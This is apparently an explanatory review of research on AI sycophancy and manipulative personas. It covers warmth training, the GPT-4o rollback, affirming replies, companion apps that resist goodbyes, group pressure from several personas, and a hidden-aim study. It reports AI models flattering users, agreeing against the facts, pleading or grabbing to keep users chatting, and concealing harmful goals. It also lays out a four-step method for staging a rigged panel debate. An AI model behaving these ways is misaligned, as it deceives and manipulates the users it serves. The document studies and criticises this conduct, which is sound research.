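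The original and warm models answered questions from four tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse cases.

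The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives an example of such an error. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might start by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. Some revealed something about the user, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and some stated a false belief.

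| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Much of this increase is not sycophancy. The warm models made 7.4 points more errors even when users added nothing, and so had stated no belief to agree with. When users stated a false belief, the gap grew by about 4 more points, which is a better estimate of how much warmth increased agreement. Sadness had about the same effect as a false belief, even though sad users had said nothing untrue. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

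### Was it the warmth or the training?

Further training can damage a model whatever the style of the answers. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' rates to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was significant in 79% of comparisons.

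The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but this explained little of the rise in errors. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that warm models should also be compared with models trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters this way, and training on the unaltered answers did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, or more. For example, Llama 8B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% with either kind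 of training. They blame the mismatch between training on long chats and testing on single questions.

Both findings could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues trained only their larger models to be cold, and Llama 8B was the only model whose general knowledge suffered, so further training may harm small models whatever the style. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations. Their neutral version kept ChatGPT's original answers, while the warm version was a rewrite, so the two may have differed in quality as well as tone.

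In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues built two versions of a smaller training set that matched the tests. One was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With either version, most of the damage disappeared. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its usual answers under pressure, the warm version lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points, and all three scored lower with it than with the varied version. Applying warmth to every kind of question therefore probably does some harm, though training itself may explain part of the rise in errors, at least in small models.

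### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update meant to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, but ChatGPT began praising almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes users' reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

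By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account on 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no experiment that separated their effects.

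The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they give a thumbs-up. The researchers haven't tested this.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so they could easily share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over personality concerns even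 when trial results look good.

OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of its users had made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Later evidence supports this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user. Putting the profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

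### Must warmth cost accuracy?

Some tests count sympathy as a form of sycophancy, which makes warmth and accuracy look more opposed than they are. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sympathy and sycophancy separately. Suppose a user insists that the Earth is flat and says that his friends humiliated him for saying so. A good assistant tells him that the Earth is round and acknowledges that the experience was painful. An assistant that agrees with him to make him feel better is sycophantic. One that corrects him but ignores the humiliation fails on the other scale, which measures how well an assistant responds to what users share about themselves.

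In these tests, an AI model played users who pressed their case over five messages, and another AI model scored the conversations. With ordinary instructions, eight recent models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy. Grok 4.6 was also the coldest, failing on the second scale in 26% of the scenarios that tested for coldness. But a model can be less sycophantic without being cold, since GPT-6-Astra was sycophantic almost as rarely (27%) and failed on the second scale only 1% of the time.

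Pulipaka and colleagues then tried two other system prompts. In the accuracy prompt, they told the models to put accuracy first. In the balanced prompt, they kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but also asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what users had shared.

| Share of scenarios failed | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
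| Gemini 3.8 Flash: response to the person | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra: response to the person | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt removed most of the sycophancy but made the answers much colder. In all four models the researchers tested, the balanced prompt removed less of the sycophancy but avoided the coldness. They had adjusted the balanced prompt to do well under their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that warmth reduces accuracy much less when the instructions ask for both.

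### Are newer models less sycophantic?

How sycophantic a model appears depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models score close to 0% on short, simple sycophancy questions, and treats this as a sign that the questions are now too easy. In the longer conversations studied by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

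Tests also measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and separately how often it sides with the user's opinions on topics such as politics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares the number of supporting and opposing points a model offers. It covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. This isn't always a fault, since some plans deserve more support than opposition.

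A company's newer models can also be more sycophantic than its older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

### Telling a model not to agree

The balanced prompt gave detailed guidance. A bare instruction not to be sycophantic is less reliable. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that such an instruction barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers and biased GPT-4.1 against the user. They argue that a model can't reliably work out how it would have answered without knowing the user's opinion.

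Their alternative is to put the same question to a fresh copy of the model, with the user's opinion removed, and give the copy's answer to the original model. This greatly reduced sycophancy, although the models sometimes overrode the copy's answer in the user's favour.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable personas in 13 small models and recommends adding a line such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to the prompt. The effect of an agreeable persona on sycophancy varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B was much more susceptible than GPT-OSS 20B, and in some models an explicit persona may even have reduced sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. Even with the best of them, GPT-4o mini gave sycophantic answers to 89% of the questions on one test. Developers therefore need to test an instruction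 on the model they plan to use.

### Changing the training

Developers can also try to stop training from rewarding agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the agreeing answer's advantage. This is the smallest change that prevents agreement from increasing, so the model would still agree 20% of the time, however strong the training.

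The penalty also requires software that can detect both stated and implied agreement, and training examples in which the user is known to be wrong. Without those examples, the penalty would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Other proposals concern the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often ratings reward agreement with valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing the ratings before training. They also suggest leaving out a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

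The training set with varied tones is the closest test of that last idea so far. Training on it raised Llama 8B's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, so the model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which models became sycophantic even after training on carefully filtered data, so removing obviously sycophantic examples may not be enough.

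## Why do people prefer assistants that agree with them, and what does agreement do to them?

Training can make a model sycophantic partly because the people who rate its answers like being agreed with. In experiments on personal conflicts, agreement also changed how sure people were that they had behaved well and what they planned to do next.

### How often models side with the user

Most tests of sycophancy count how often a model accepts a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming a user's actions, views or self-image. A model can affirm a user's actions while contradicting what the user says, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

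The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama that are now old. One set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. An AI grader counted how many of the models' clear verdicts affirmed the user's action.

| Prompts | Human rate of affirming | Models' average rate |
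|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts on which readers voted against the author | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions | no separate figure | 47% |

The paper's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports it as "49 percent more likely", a relative difference that understates the gap in everyday advice, where the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

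The rate for Reddit readers had to be 0% because the researchers deliberately picked posts with a verdict against the author, even though some individual readers probably took the author's side. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when compared with other human judgements, including those of paid crowdworkers. The everyday questions don't have this selection problem, but not all of the gap there is sycophancy, because affirming a sensible plan isn't a fault.

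### What an affirming answer changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts. Readers had judged each author to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the author's actions. In the third, people recalled one of their own real conflicts and discussed it with an affirming or disapproving model over eight rounds of live chat.

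The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the affirming version, on scales from 1 to 7. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. All the differences were statistically significant.

| Effect of affirmation | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
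|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smallest when people discussed their own lives. Affirmation still raised their belief that they were in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by about 10%, which are large changes for a single short chat. In messages to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

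The assistant's tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. In the first experiment, half of the people read warm, humanlike replies and half read neutral, machine-like ones, and approval swayed both groups. So removing the emojis and endearments from an assistant's persona without changing its verdicts would probably not protect anyone. In the second experiment, people who thought a reply came from a human rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but the reply influenced both groups about equally.

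The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were swayed more.

The main weakness is the lack of a neutral group. The table compares approval with disapproval, so it can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions shortly after one conversation, and people may have acted differently in the following weeks.

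### Why agreement is appealing

Participants had ordinary reasons for rating the affirming answers as better. Cheng and colleagues point out that people enjoy thinking of themselves as fair and generous, and that an affirming answer lets them do so without changing anything. Agreement can also look like a sign of good judgement, because someone who is fairly sure of her view will reasonably expect a well-informed adviser to share it. This may be part of why people trust assistants that share their opinions.

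That inference breaks down once sycophancy is possible. Suppose a user is 80% sure she is right and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be one of three kinds: a good judge that is right 90% of the time, a coin-tosser, or a sycophant that always agrees. The good judge would agree with her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), the coin-tosser 50% and the sycophant 100%. After it agrees, the probability that it is a good judge is:

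0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50 + 1.00) = 33%

That is where it started. The probability that the assistant is a sycophant has risen from 33% to 45%.

### How much is agreement worth as evidence?

An answer tells a user something only if the assistant would have been less likely to give it had the facts been different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this exact:

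new odds of being right = old odds × P(this answer if she is right) / P(this answer if she is wrong)

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and thinks there is a 60% chance that she was right, which gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. She asks an assistant that agrees with 80% of the users who are right and 30% of those who are wrong. Its answer is useful either way. If it agrees with her, her odds become 1.5 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 4, or a probability of 80%. If it disagrees, they become 1.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.43, or 30%.

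Suppose the assistant agrees with everyone. Both probabilities are 1, so her odds are 1.5 × 1 / 1 = 1.5, and she should still think she has a 60% chance of being right. An objection from a devil's advocate that objects to everyone shouldn't change her estimate either, because it would have objected whether she was right or wrong.

A user who doesn't realise this will treat each reply as if it came from the discerning assistant. The table shows what happens if she keeps asking and counts every reply as new evidence.

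| Replies so far | What she should believe | What she believes after constant agreement | What she believes after constant objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% | 3% |

Out of 100 women in her position, 60 would be right no matter how often they asked. After the assistant agreed three times, all 100 would be 97% sure they were right, including the 40 who were wrong. If it always objected instead, the 60 who were right would be almost certain they were wrong.

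Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, and Cheng and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of where. On average, the models affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. Even if the models had also affirmed every poster who was in the right, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a poster was right by only 1 / 0.51, or about 1.96. Someone who began with an even chance of being right should therefore be no more than 66% confident after a model approves. That makes an average model's approval weak evidence, although the estimate assumes that the readers' verdicts were correct.

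This applies only to the assistant's verdict. The assistant also gives reasons, which a user can check. If a devil's advocate reminds the woman that her sister had already apologised, she has a good reason to think again, even though the assistant would have objected anyway. An agreeable assistant can mention true facts too, but it may mention only the ones that favour her, and a one-sided selection of true facts is much harder to notice than an error.

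### When the assistant chooses the examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what such a selection does to someone who reasons perfectly. Their user has seen some evidence, forms a guess about how something works and tells a chatbot what it is. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and supplies new examples from the real world. A sycophantic one supplies examples that would be typical if the guess were true. The user doesn't know about this and updates her beliefs in the normal way:

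belief in a rule after n examples ∝ earlier belief × P(example 1 if the rule is true) × … × P(example n if the rule is true)

This product ends up favouring the rule that best predicts the world when she sees real-world examples, which brings her closer to the truth, but it ends up favouring her own guess when the examples are generated from that guess.

A classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how strong the effect can be. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers", a user guesses "even numbers going up by two", and only numbers up to 20 are allowed. There are 1,000 sequences of three even numbers, counting repeats, but only 8 go up by two. A sycophantic chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If she takes this as a random example, it had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under her rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the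 true rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of her wrong guess by 125. If the chatbot had instead picked any three even numbers at random, there was a 99.2% chance that the sequence would not have fit her guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the sycophantic chatbot doesn't change its users' belief in the true rule on average. If 10% of people start with the right guess, they become surer of it, while the other 90% become surer of their wrong guesses. The proof assumes that people's guesses are spread in proportion to how plausible each rule is given the first evidence, but it doesn't assume vanity or wishful thinking.

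They tested the idea on 557 people, using this puzzle and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6, then two more sequences from the chatbot. Each time, they stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
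| Sequences that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot hardly ever found the rule, yet they grew slightly more confident. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, but even if every dropout had failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would have been about 25%.

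The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. Confidence moved in opposite directions depending on whether sequences fitted the guess or broke it, but sequences that fitted did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries (p = 0.143). The researchers call the default chatbot statistically equivalent to the one that confirmed guesses, but their equivalence margin for discovery was 11.9 percentage points, which is wide for comparing rates of 6% and 8%.

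A fifth version of the chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering language seems to have mattered less than what the assistant left out.

It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a user's guess as a request for examples that fit, which is often what people want. The user gets the same misleading evidence either way.

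A number puzzle has low stakes, and people may hold on to political or personal beliefs for other reasons. Rathje and colleagues studied political attitudes in three experiments, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*. According to Batista and Griffiths, the team found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterwards.

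### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some users become attached to an agreeable assistant. In August 2025, a few months after rolling back the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. When it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again.

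Some of these users probably missed the flattery, but people can also miss a familiar writing style or a tool they had built their work around. Users can become attached to less agreeable personas too. The user who asked Microsoft to bring back Copilot's Real Talk mode missed an assistant that pushed back. Protests come from the people who care most, so they don't show how common attachment is.

*She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika, an app sold as a companion, based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews. Many valued humanlike qualities, such as replies that seemed to fit their feelings, as well as things no friend can offer, including constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance". Some people confided in ChatGPT and others used Replika as a writing assistant, so a product's marketing doesn't determine who gets attached to it. Participants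 could form deep attachments without regarding the chatbot as a full person.

Feeling understood seems to be an important reason people prefer assistants that agree with them. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes research in which talking about deeper subjects made people feel closer to a chatbot only indirectly. They disclosed more about themselves, which gave the chatbot more chances to respond supportively, and the supportive responses made them feel connected.

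The appeal of agreement can wear off. TechRadar interviewed people who had turned to a chatbot during a hard time for its article *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*. All those who had relied on the chatbot heavily came to find its validation exaggerated or hollow. One of them, Abbey, pasted in a conversation with her boss, and the chatbot began to validate the boss by mistake. This showed her that it would have agreed with either of them, which the woman in the Bayes example did not know.

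### When validation helps

Many people who confide in an assistant aren't asking who was right. According to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026), a Pew survey found that one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Some of them can't afford a therapist or don't want to burden their friends. Without a validating chatbot, they may have no support at all, so comparing the chatbot with a wise and candid friend would be unfair.

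There is good evidence that people find AI support comforting. *The AI empathy paradox* describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which people could choose an empathetic response from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. But when people read the responses, they rated the AI's as more empathetic, more validating and better at making them feel heard.

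Evidence of lasting benefit is weaker. In a trial described in Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?*, 130 people discussed a relationship problem with Amanda, an empathetic chatbot based on GPT-4. Another 128 wrote about one from the viewpoint of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including satisfaction with the relationship, and the gains were still there two weeks later. On most measures, the groups did not differ significantly.

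This is encouraging because it shows that a warm chatbot can do about as well as an established exercise. However, the trial had no untreated group, and people often seek help when things are at their worst, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The trial also didn't compare a validating Amanda with a more challenging one. The writing exercise worked by asking people to step outside their own view, which the affirming answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rarely encouraged.

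A supportive chatbot may be a poor substitute for even a stranger in relieving loneliness. Li and colleagues compared the two over repeated daily conversations and found that the stranger reduced loneliness more, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Validation is easiest to defend when it applies to feelings. An assistant can acknowledge a woman's anger after a quarrel without saying that her sister was to blame. Ashleigh Golden, a clinical psychologist quoted by The Next Web, thinks people can use AI as a "pre-processing space" to turn a messy feeling into something they can bring to their partner. She sees a danger when they stop bringing those feelings to their partner.

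## How can a persona manipulate its user, and what protects against it?

An agreeable assistant can keep someone talking even if nobody intended it to. Some companion apps go further and try to stop people from leaving. A persona can also manipulate people by appearing to have a whole group's support, or by pursuing a hidden purpose.

### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a continuing relationship with an AI character. Most earn money from subscriptions, adverts or paid extras, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, rising to more than half among some of the longest. Farewells let the software detect when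 a user is about to leave, and they are more likely to come from users who are already heavily engaged.

The researchers tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and found attempts to prolong the conversation in 59% of them on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish and would be 31% with it included.

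De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of these tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion based on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines adapted from the apps, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

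| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages the user sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("Wait, what?") | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hint of something to come ("before you go…") | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
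| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer. The paper reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but from a very low starting point, since most people left at once after a neutral goodbye. The most effective line added about three messages and 82 seconds. It also called for a reply, which a neutral goodbye doesn't, so some of the increase may come from ordinary turn-taking. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative line, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% did so politely, including one who wrote "You take care of yourself too" to a chatbot that had pleaded with them to stay.

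Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines. Enjoyment explained none of it, which is good evidence that people weren't staying for fun. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

The ratings in the last column suggest that customers would punish neediness and restraint but not the hint, which held people longest. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to leave the app. A company that tested these lines and kept the most profitable one would probably keep the hint.

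It is less clear how far companies design these replies deliberately. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may grab someone's arm because its creator wrote it that way. The tests show how often the replies occur, and Flourish shows that an app can avoid them.

### When several personas agree

People can feel pressure from a group even when they know that every member is a machine. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. In each discussion, all the agents held the same opinion. The researchers wrote the main arguments in advance and used the same ones for every group size, so larger groups had more agents but no extra main arguments.

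When the agents disagreed with the user, three of them moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved opinions 0.16 points the other way. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because their unanimity made people resist. When the agents agreed with the user, people who met five of them became more extreme in their opinions than those who met three, but neither group differed significantly from people who met one.

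More agents created more pressure to agree. Of the people with one agent, 3% said they had felt pushed to agree, compared with 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. One person with five agents likened them to "a high school clique". Yet people with more agents did not report giving the agents' views more weight as information. Song and colleagues conclude that people shifted their views because they wanted to fit in. This is plausible, but each condition had only about 30 people, and the shift was significant for just one of the two topics. A host agent also pointed out when the other agents all agreed, which may have made the participant feel singled out.

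On questions of fact, people may well treat agreement as evidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, one opposed and two supported. In the last, one opposed at first and the other two joined it one after the other. On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest. On matters of value, the differences between versions were smaller and less consistent, which may explain why Song's participants, who discussed social issues, did not see agreement as better evidence.

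The version in which agents changed sides moved opinions less than unanimous opposition did, but by the end its participants were more confident than those who had faced a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement feels like evidence piling up, but some participants found it suspicious, particularly when an agent switched without giving a reason.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the advisers could have made different mistakes. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a user has no idea of the answer. After one recommendation, she should be 70% confident. If three independent advisers agree, the calculation is:

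odds of being right = (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, or about 93%

If the three personas are one model under three names and always make the same mistakes, she should still be 70% confident. A user who takes them for independent advisers will be far too confident.

Panels can help when their members differ. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time, but they erred on different cases. People did better with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while widespread disagreement confused people. Giving the advisers a humanlike manner did not increase conformity on average, so the number of advisers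 that agree may matter more than how humanlike they seem.

### How a company could stage a debate

Ghosh and colleagues, who proposed the multi-persona interface, warned that a company could use one to present a debate with a prearranged outcome. Suppose the charity's director asks a panel of four personas which rota software to buy, and the company behind the panel earns a commission on one product. It could fix the result in four steps:

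1. Write the winning product into every persona's system prompt.
2. Give the winner its best arguments and its rivals their weaker ones.
3. Have the Skeptic object to the winner's price, then give way when the Fact Checker mentions a discount for charities.
4. Have a synthesiser announce that the panel agrees.

Every statement in this debate could be true. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing which facts to disclose can change someone's decision without any lies. The director would also have seen an objection raised and answered, which makes the outcome look tested.

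Researchers have come closest to testing the third step. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an agent based on GPT-4.1 encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. A second agent, called Yuu, joined some of them and seemed to be another member of the audience. Yuu began as a sceptic and either changed its position in the third turn or stayed sceptical to the end. In some versions, Yuu and the participant chatted about everyday habits first.

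When Yuu, the second agent, made small talk and was then persuaded, people's attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale than when Yuu made small talk but held out. Sasaki and Inaba take this as evidence that people copied Yuu. But compared with having no second agent, a persuaded Yuu increased the attitude change by about 0.27 points after small talk and reduced it by about 0.16 points without small talk, and neither difference was significant. The clearer result is that the persuader was 0.36 points less effective with a Yuu who held out than it was alone.

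A persona that pretends to be persuaded may add little to a good sales pitch, while an unconvinced bystander gives people some protection. But a company that controls every persona can make sure that none of them stays unconvinced.

Lee and Lee propose labels showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, a short record of why an agent changed its position, and a rule that an agent needs outside evidence before it can switch sides. They haven't tested these ideas. A label showing that all four voices draw on the same memory and sources would help the director count them as one adviser, but it wouldn't reveal the commission. An auditor could also run the panel many times with the product names swapped. The debate would be a sham if the same name kept winning whatever its features.

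### A hidden purpose behind a helpful manner

A single friendly or neutral assistant can conceal a purpose just as well as a panel. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a harmful aim for each of eight topics and told it never to reveal that it had one. When people asked about managing their money, for example, it nudged them towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, appeals to authority and claims that an opportunity was scarce.

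Before chatting with the agent, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. Among the 250 who used an ordinary chat window, belief in the statement the agent promoted rose by 15.3 points after seven to ten messages. They rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 5.0 out of 7, but found its advice slightly biased (4.3 out of 7).

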